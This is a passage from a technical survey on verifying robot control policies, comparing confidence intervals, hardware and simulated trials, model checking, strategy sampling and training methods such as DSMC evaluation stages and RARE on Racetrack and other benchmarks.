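A related scenario-based method estimates individual transition probabilities. *What Are the Odds?* proves that the method's interval equals a Clopper-Pearson interval with the permitted error divided by the number of samples, which makes it wider than necessary. For the rover's 1,000 steps, the interval's upper end would be about 0.021 instead of 0.0116.

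Shared parameters can also save data. If a rover's wheels slip with the same probability in each of 100 cells, ten steps in each cell give 1,000 samples of that one probability, rather than ten samples of each of 100 probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) is about learning the parameters of such models.

### Trials on the robot itself

Repeated trials on the physical robot need no transition model. If they are independent and take place under the same conditions, each one is a yes-or-no result like a simulated run, and the same intervals apply. But hardware trials are slow, so there are usually few of them. For a policy that succeeds in 90% of its trials, the Clopper-Pearson intervals are:

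| Trials | Successes | 95% interval for the success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 20 | 18 | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% |

Twenty trials are also too few for most comparisons. Suppose one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in about 24% of comparisons.

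Verifying a safety limit requires far more trials. At ten minutes each, the 299 crash-free trials needed for a 1% limit take 50 hours, and the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% limit take three weeks without a break. Clement and colleagues drove a shielded race car past six real obstacles, which is a useful demonstration but weak statistical evidence. Even if each obstacle counted as an independent trial, six successes would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 39%.

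### Combining simulated and real trials

A simulator can provide thousands of runs, but its success rate may differ from the robot's. To correct for this, an engineer can repeat each real trial in the simulator with the same starting position and obstacles. The average difference between the paired results estimates the simulator's error. The engineer then subtracts this estimate from the success rate in a much larger set of simulated runs.

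Pairing each real trial with a simulated one helps if the simulator predicts which trials will succeed. Suppose the robot succeeds 70% of the time, so a single real result has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the simulator and the robot disagree in 7% of the pairs, the difference between their results has variance of about 0.07. Fifty paired trials are then about as informative as 150 real trials alone, provided there are enough simulated runs to add almost no error.

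The benefit usually disappears when crashes are rare. At a success rate of 99%, a real result has a variance of 0.0099, and disagreement in 1% of the pairs produces the same variance. If the simulator never crashes, the paired results contain no more information about crashes than the real trials alone. The usual large-sample intervals are also unreliable when there are few pairs. For example, fifty pairs without a disagreement would give an estimated error of 0 and an interval of zero width.

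Engineers can also try to bound the difference between the simulator and the robot at each step. If the two produce different next states with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the crash probabilities of a run of $H$ steps differ by at most $H\varepsilon$. If a policy crashes in 0.5% of simulated 50-step runs, this bound guarantees that it meets a 1% limit on the robot only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.0001. Few simulators of contact, friction or moving people are likely to be that accurate. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every difference could lead to a crash.

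### Errors outside the intervals

A confidence interval covers the error from having a limited number of samples, but it does not cover errors in the assumptions behind them.

A missing variable can make the recorded shares misleading. Suppose the rover crashes in 0.1% of steps when its motor is cool and in 2% when it is hot, but the model leaves out the temperature. On short test trips, the motor is hot 10% of the time, so the overall share is 0.29%, well below the 0.9% limit. On longer trips, the motor is hot half the time, and the share rises to 1.05%. More short trips would only narrow the interval around 0.29%, which is too low for longer trips. Missing states cause a similar problem. Suilen and colleagues assume that the list of possible transitions is complete, so a transition that the engineer left out keeps a probability of zero regardless of how much data is collected.

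Hardware trials are often dependent as well. An engineer who runs 15 trials a day for 20 days has 300 results, but those from the same day share a floor, a battery charge and a camera calibration. If the correlation between results from the same day is 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about

$$\frac{300}{1 + 14 \times 0.2} \approx 79$$

independent ones. Without a crash, they would support a limit of roughly 3.7% instead of 1%.

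Conditions can also change after testing, for example when a warehouse gets a new floor. Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in unfamiliar settings among the known weaknesses of learned robot policies. A new floor may therefore affect the policy's choices as well as the robot's movements, and intervals estimated on the old floor don't account for either effect.

Sensor errors need their own measurements. Suppose a drone's camera misses 1% of obstacles, the drone passes two on each flight, and every missed obstacle causes a crash. The drone then crashes on about 2% of its flights, even if the engineer has measured every movement probability perfectly.

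## Which method tells most, and on which tasks?

Racetrack is one of the few tasks on which researchers have compared several of these methods directly. In *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, Hartmanns and Klauck (2022) looked at three ways to obtain a policy for the car: exhaustive model checking, strategy sampling, and training a neural network that a statistical model checker then examines. All three run in the Modest Toolset, which includes modes. Racetrack suits this comparison because every variant in Perspicuous Computing's *Racetrack Variants* is a JANI model, which most model checkers can read.

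The experiments showed trade-offs between the methods, partly because they have different goals. A model checker computes the highest probability of finishing that any policy can achieve, and produces a policy as a by-product. Strategy sampling and training each produce a policy without showing how far it is from the best one.

Training can build on earlier attempts, whereas each sampled policy is a fresh guess, so sampling works only if good policies are common.

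In *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) measured how sampling performs as a model grows. In one benchmark, several stations share a network channel, and the task is to find the policy that minimizes the probability that any station sends its message successfully.

| Stations | Optimal value (Storm) | Best policy found by sampling | Random choice at every step |
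|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The sampled values have an error of up to 0.01, so the first can be below the optimum. With eight stations, Storm still found the optimum within an hour, while the best sampled policy was more than ten times worse. With 13 stations, Storm ran out of resources. Sampling still gave an answer, 0.56, but nobody knows how close that is to the optimum.

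Tools have changed since 2022, mostly by combining these methods. The Modest Toolset now offers Q-learning with a table alongside strategy sampling, COOL-MC can check policies that sample their actions, and PyDSMC works without a formal model. Klauck's dissertation on another tool, Modysh, includes proofs that its algorithms are correct and optimal. Modysh was competitive with leading model checkers on established benchmarks and outperformed them on very large state spaces. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues described support for hidden state as in its infancy. Their competition used 229 benchmarks for listing a model's states but only three for POMDPs.

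### Why train a policy that a model checker could compute?

If a model checker can analyse a task completely, it can usually output an optimal policy as well. Training a network on the same task then takes extra work and often gives a worse result. This objection applies to much of the published evidence. The three main Racetrack maps in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) have at most 99,764, 155,136 and 299,008 states. Exhaustive model checking can handle a few million, so these maps can be solved without reinforcement learning.

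The case for learning is stronger on larger tasks. Gros, Müller and colleagues also trained agents to cross a small grid with a door and randomly moving obstacles, a task with about 30 billion states. Ordinary deep Q-learning never found the goal, but their own method did. Time limits can also make model checking difficult. In *Digging for Decision Trees*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) modelled transport in an open-pit mine, where the aim is to earn as much as possible within a time limit. Model checkers handle such limits by dividing continuous time into small steps, which makes the state explosion worse. This made model checking infeasible even for small mines, so Budde and colleagues used strategy sampling and Q-learning instead.

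Hidden state is an equally good reason to use learning. In the Lexpop experiments, controllers extracted from trained networks clearly beat those from a dedicated solver on the five largest models, but not on the two smallest.

A third reply is that learned policies are compact, but compactness starts to matter only at about the size where model checking fails anyway. A model checker normally outputs a table with one row per state. At 4 bits per action, the table for the largest of the three Racetrack maps needs about 150 kilobytes, while a network with 15 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and nine outputs has 5,769 parameters and needs 23 kilobytes. Any robot's computer can hold either. For the task with 30 billion states, a table would need several gigabytes. Compactness isn't an argument for reinforcement learning in particular, because a program can also compress an optimal policy into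 a decision tree.

Model checking requires an explicit model of the task, but many tasks exist only as simulator code. For those tasks, the engineer has to rely on simulated runs.

The evidence therefore supports learning when the model is large or some of the state is hidden, and learning is necessary when there is a simulator but no model. For a fully observable task with fewer than a few million states, the model checker is the better choice for computing the policy. Such tasks are still useful for testing new methods against exact answers.

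### From a small model to a large one

The method of Azeem and colleagues finds a policy for a large model without analysing that model. Many huge models are written as small programs in which a parameter, such as the number of stations, has a large value. Storm solves one or two versions with a small value and records the optimal action in each state that the optimal policy reaches. A standard algorithm then learns a decision tree from these records. Each branch compares one variable with a constant, so the tree also gives an action in states that don't exist in the small versions.

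Their running example shows how well this can work. An agent, such as a robot, has to pass through $k$ blocks. Each block has two positions, and in each position one action moves the robot forward and the other wastes time. Leaving any block except the last puts the robot in a dead end with probability 0.5. The algorithm needs only the three actions recorded in the one-block version to learn a tree with a single comparison that is optimal for every number of blocks.

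Even so, a proof for one size doesn't carry over. The probability of success is

$$0.5^{\,k-1},$$

which is 1 for one block, 0.5 for two and about 0.002 for ten. The policy is still the best possible, but the task has become almost impossible. The same thing happens to a rover that has a 0.1% risk of crashing in each cell. It meets a 1% limit on a route of ten cells, with a total risk of 0.996%, and breaks it on a route of eleven.

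On 13 of 21 benchmark families, the trees were close to optimal wherever Storm could compute the optimum. On two of the other eight, they did better than strategy sampling. The table shows some of the results. A dash means the sampled runs were too long to finish, and "unknown" means Storm ran out of time or memory.

| Task | Version | Optimal value | Decision tree | Strategy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
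| Philosophers sharing forks: someone eats (higher is better) | 21 philosophers | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| | 34 philosophers | unknown | 1 | 0.49 |
| Mars rover (higher is better) | $n$ = 21,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| | $n$ = 10, $x$ = 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 | – |
| Shared channel: all stations send (higher is better) | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Pac-Man: crash (lower is better) | 5 steps | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
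| | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 |

The Mars rover's tree came from a version of the model with $n = 1$ and $x = 0.01$. It was still optimal at $n = 21{,}000$, where the model is thousands of times larger, but it failed when $x$ rose to 0.89. Changing $x$ alters the model's transition probabilities but not its states, and the tree can only compare state variables, so it can't respond to the change. For a real robot, a new floor surface may therefore matter more than a larger building.

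In the channel task, the best policy depends on every station, but a tree learned from two or three stations contains no comparisons for the fourth and fifth. In Pac-Man, the parameter is the number of steps the player has to survive. A policy that is optimal for a few steps can lead the player into a position where surviving for long is impossible, because the short version has no penalty for this. The crash probability rose from 0.55 to 1, although a policy optimised for the whole period can keep it at 0.55.

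The engineer can still check the policy on the large model, through its Markov chain or by simulation. Azeem and colleagues computed exact values in all but four cases. Each exact value is also a bound on the optimum, though not always a useful one. For 34 philosophers, Storm could not solve the MDP, but the tree's value is 1, so the tree must be optimal because no probability can be higher. In Pac-Man with 300 steps, the tree's crash probability is also 1, but there the goal is the lowest value, and a bound of at most 1 holds for any probability.

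A proof for all sizes must show how the result for each size follows from the result for the one before. This is simple for the blocks because each additional block always halves the probability of success, which gives the formula above. Nobody has an equally simple relation between sizes for a trained network that receives the whole map as input, so each map needs its own check.

### Policies close to the limit

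Exact computation is most useful when a policy's crash probability is close to the allowed limit, because simulation then needs many more runs while model checking takes the same amount of work. A policy that crashes in half of its runs doesn't need exact analysis. Suppose an engineer wants to show at 95% confidence that the crash probability is below 1%, and wants a policy that meets this limit to have at least an 80% chance of passing. If the true crash probability is 0.1%, about 470 runs are enough. The rover's long route, at 0.56%, needs about 2,500 runs, and a policy at 0.9% needs about 59,000.

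The result near the limit is also the most sensitive to errors in the model. If a model checker computes a crash probability of 0.9%, and the real crash probabilities are 12% higher than in the model file, the policy breaks the limit. An exact calculation settles a close case only if the engineer knows the transition probabilities to within a margin smaller than the distance between the result and the limit.

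Close cases can also appear during training, when a policy that used to be safe becomes less so. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) tracked the success rate of a robot learning to navigate without a map, along with the share of a set of inputs for which the network's decisions satisfied given safety properties. After many successful rounds of training, when the task looked solved, that share dropped. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have had no reason to stop training earlier or keep an older version of the network.

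### Weak starting cells

An average over starting positions can hide places where the policy usually fails. Suppose a car can start in any of 100 cells, and it reaches the finish with probability 99% from 95 of them and 20% from the other five. The average is 95%, which looks acceptable, although 81% of all failures begin in those five cells. With a reward of 100 for finishing and −50 for crashing, the average reward before discounting is about 93, which also hides the problem.

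A map of success probabilities, with one estimate per starting cell, makes such places visible. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) describes a way to use these maps during training, which the Saarland group behind DSMC first proposed in 2021. Training pauses at regular intervals, and DSMC estimates the policy's performance from each starting cell, with the car at rest. One version of the method then starts more training runs in weak cells. If $E(i)$ is the estimated success probability from cell $i$ and all cells were equally likely at first, the new probability of starting there is

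$$p(i) = \frac{1 - E(i)}{\sum_j \bigl(1 - E(j)\bigr)}.$$

In the example, 81% of the training runs would start in the five weak cells, instead of 5%. The other version chooses starting cells as before but reuses recorded steps more often if they come from runs that began in a weak cell.

The evaluation can measure the probability of reaching the finish instead of the training reward, and its results can then guide the training. Reaching the finish is too sparse a reward to train on directly.

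On Racetrack, the car trained for 10,000 runs before the first of ten evaluations and another 10,000 after each one. Accelerations failed half the time on two of the maps and 10% of the time on the third, Maze, which has long, narrow passages. With deep Q-learning, the evaluation stages reduced the variance in return across starting cells by up to about 40%. The improvement was clearest on Maze, particularly in dead ends, where the car first has to drive away from the finish. The average return rose only slightly, partly because most of the ordinary policies were already near-optimal.

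The benefit varied with the map and the learning algorithm. On the simplest map, the probability of finishing didn't improve. With a different algorithm, an actor-critic method, the car could not find the finish from most of the Maze map. The evaluation stages enlarged the area from which it could, but most of the map remained unsolved. The published figures show the best of several training runs for each method, so a typical run may gain more or less than 40%.

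The comparison also leaves out the runs used for evaluation, since it equalized only the number of training runs across methods. The evaluations allowed an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, which takes up to 738 runs per cell by Hoeffding's inequality. On a map with 600 starting cells, that is about 443,000 runs per evaluation, compared with the 10,000 training runs that follow. An adaptive stopping rule needs fewer. It is still unclear whether ordinary training would have caught up if given the same total number of simulated steps.

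### Weak policy or difficult cell?

A low success probability doesn't show whether more training would help. Suppose the car finishes with probability 0.4 from each of two cells, but the best possible policy would finish with probability 0.45 from the first and 0.95 from the second. The formula above gives both cells the same number of training runs, although nearly all the possible improvement is in the second.

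Gros, Müller and colleagues address this by estimating regret, the difference between the optimal value and the current one. Their method, RARE, also works for tasks with only one or two starting cells, which the earlier evaluation stages could not handle directly. During training, it saves states where the network's predictions are poor or where the agent has seldom been. DSMC evaluates a selection of these states every 10,000 runs, and later training runs can start from them. Starting from a saved state requires a simulator that can restore it, or a second policy that drives the agent back to it.

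RARE doesn't know the optimal value, so it uses the best result that any earlier policy achieved from similar states:

$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_\pi(s).$$

If there is no earlier result, it assumes that success is certain, which directs training towards new states. If every earlier policy did badly in a region, the estimated regret there can be too small, and training then moves elsewhere even though a good policy may exist.

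On one Racetrack map, the car reached the finish with probability 0.50 after training with ordinary deep Q-learning, 0.65 with the established exploration method Go-Explore, and 0.74 with RARE. Another map was designed with narrow passages that limit what any policy can achieve. A version of RARE without the regret estimate spent too much of its training in those passages and ended with clearly worse results. On the simplest of the three main maps, RARE was no better than the other methods.

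These averages leave out training runs in which the agent never learned to reach the goal. If five of ten runs failed and the other five averaged 0.74, the published figure would be 0.74, but an engineer who trained one policy could expect 0.37. The results also don't show how close 0.74 is to the best possible value. A model checker could have computed the true regret for every state on maps of this size, which would have shown how accurate the estimates were and how much room for improvement remained.

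### Choosing a method

The table compares what each method can establish. "Exact" means exact for the given model, apart from numerical error.

| Method | Needs | Covers | Certainty | Cost grows with | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking of the full MDP | all states and probabilities | every policy | exact | number of states | runs out of memory |
| Model checking of one policy | the same model, explored step by step | one fixed policy | exact | states the policy reaches, network queries | the robot runs a different version of the policy |
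| Statistical model checking | a simulator | one fixed policy | confidence level | rarity of failures, closeness to the limit | unfinished runs, reporting the best of many policies |
| Strategy sampling | an MDP it can simulate | the policies it draws | confidence level | rarity of good policies | misses the good policies |
| PAC learning without a time limit | a simulator and extra knowledge, such as $p_{\min}$ | the policy it learns | chosen probability | samples per state and action | the extra knowledge is wrong |
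| Extraction of a finite-state controller | a POMDP | the controller, not the network | exact | states times memory nodes | the controller performs worse than the network |
| Absolute shield | all possible transitions | every policy that obeys it | certain | number of states | a missing transition, or a robot that never reaches its goal |
| Step-wise verification | only the network | single decisions | proof | neurons and inputs | safe decisions add up to an unsafe run |
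| Certificate | a model of the robot's motion | whole runs from certified states | proof | number of variables | few states get certified |
| Interval MDP | recorded transitions | every policy | confidence level | samples per transition | conditions change |
| Trials on the robot | the robot | one policy in the tested conditions | confidence level | time per trial | too few trials |

A reasonable order of work follows from the costs:

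1. Write down the property, its limit and the starting states before training, so that the results cannot influence them.
2. If the robot sees its full state and the model has at most a few million states, compute the optimal value. If even the optimum misses the limit, change the task or the hardware, because no training will help. If it meets the limit, use the optimal policy or keep its value as a reference for the trained one.
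3. If the full model is too large, train a policy and try to build its Markov chain. If that is too large as well, use partial exploration, or simulated runs with a sound interval and a number of runs fixed in advance.
4. If the robot has only sensor readings, extract a finite-state controller from the trained network, check it, and run that controller on the robot.
5. Estimate the success probability separately for each starting region. Where it is low, compare it with the optimum or with the best earlier policy before paying for more training.
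6. If crashes during training would do real damage, compute a shield first. This requires a complete list of possible transitions, even if nobody knows their probabilities.
7. Before the robot goes into use, replace the most important probabilities in the model with intervals from recorded data, repeat the check, and reserve some trials on the robot for conditions that the model leaves out.

For continuous states, certificates can replace the second and third steps if the robot has few state variables and its motion can be modelled well. Otherwise, simulation is usually the only practical choice. Step-wise verification is worth adding for specific rules, such as never driving forward when an obstacle is directly ahead.

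### Three claims about the rover

The evidence about the two-route rover supports claims of different strength. The first comes from the equations:

In the model with the stated probabilities, a rover that always takes the long route has a 0.56% chance of crashing on one trip from the start. No other policy has a lower chance of crashing.

The second sentence needs the analysis of the full MDP. Checking the long route alone would support only the first.

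Suppose next that an engineer has trained a network and tested it in a simulator:

The trained network, always taking its most likely action, crashed once in 473 simulated trips from the start. The number of trips was fixed in advance, and every trip ended at the goal or in a crash. At 95% confidence, the network's crash probability per trip in this simulator is below 1%.

If the engineer chose the network because it did best of twenty in the same test, they cannot make this claim without correcting for that choice or doing a new set of runs. The claim also doesn't cover a rover that samples its actions.

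The last claim uses the 1,000 steps, 5 of them crashes, that the engineer recorded on the real rover:

> If the recorded steps are independent and conditions stay the same, then with 95% confidence the real rover has at most a 1.3% chance of crashing between the halfway point and the end of its trip.

This doesn't establish the 1% limit. It also doesn't cover the whole trip, because the recordings begin at the halfway point and the only evidence that the first leg is free of risk comes from the model.
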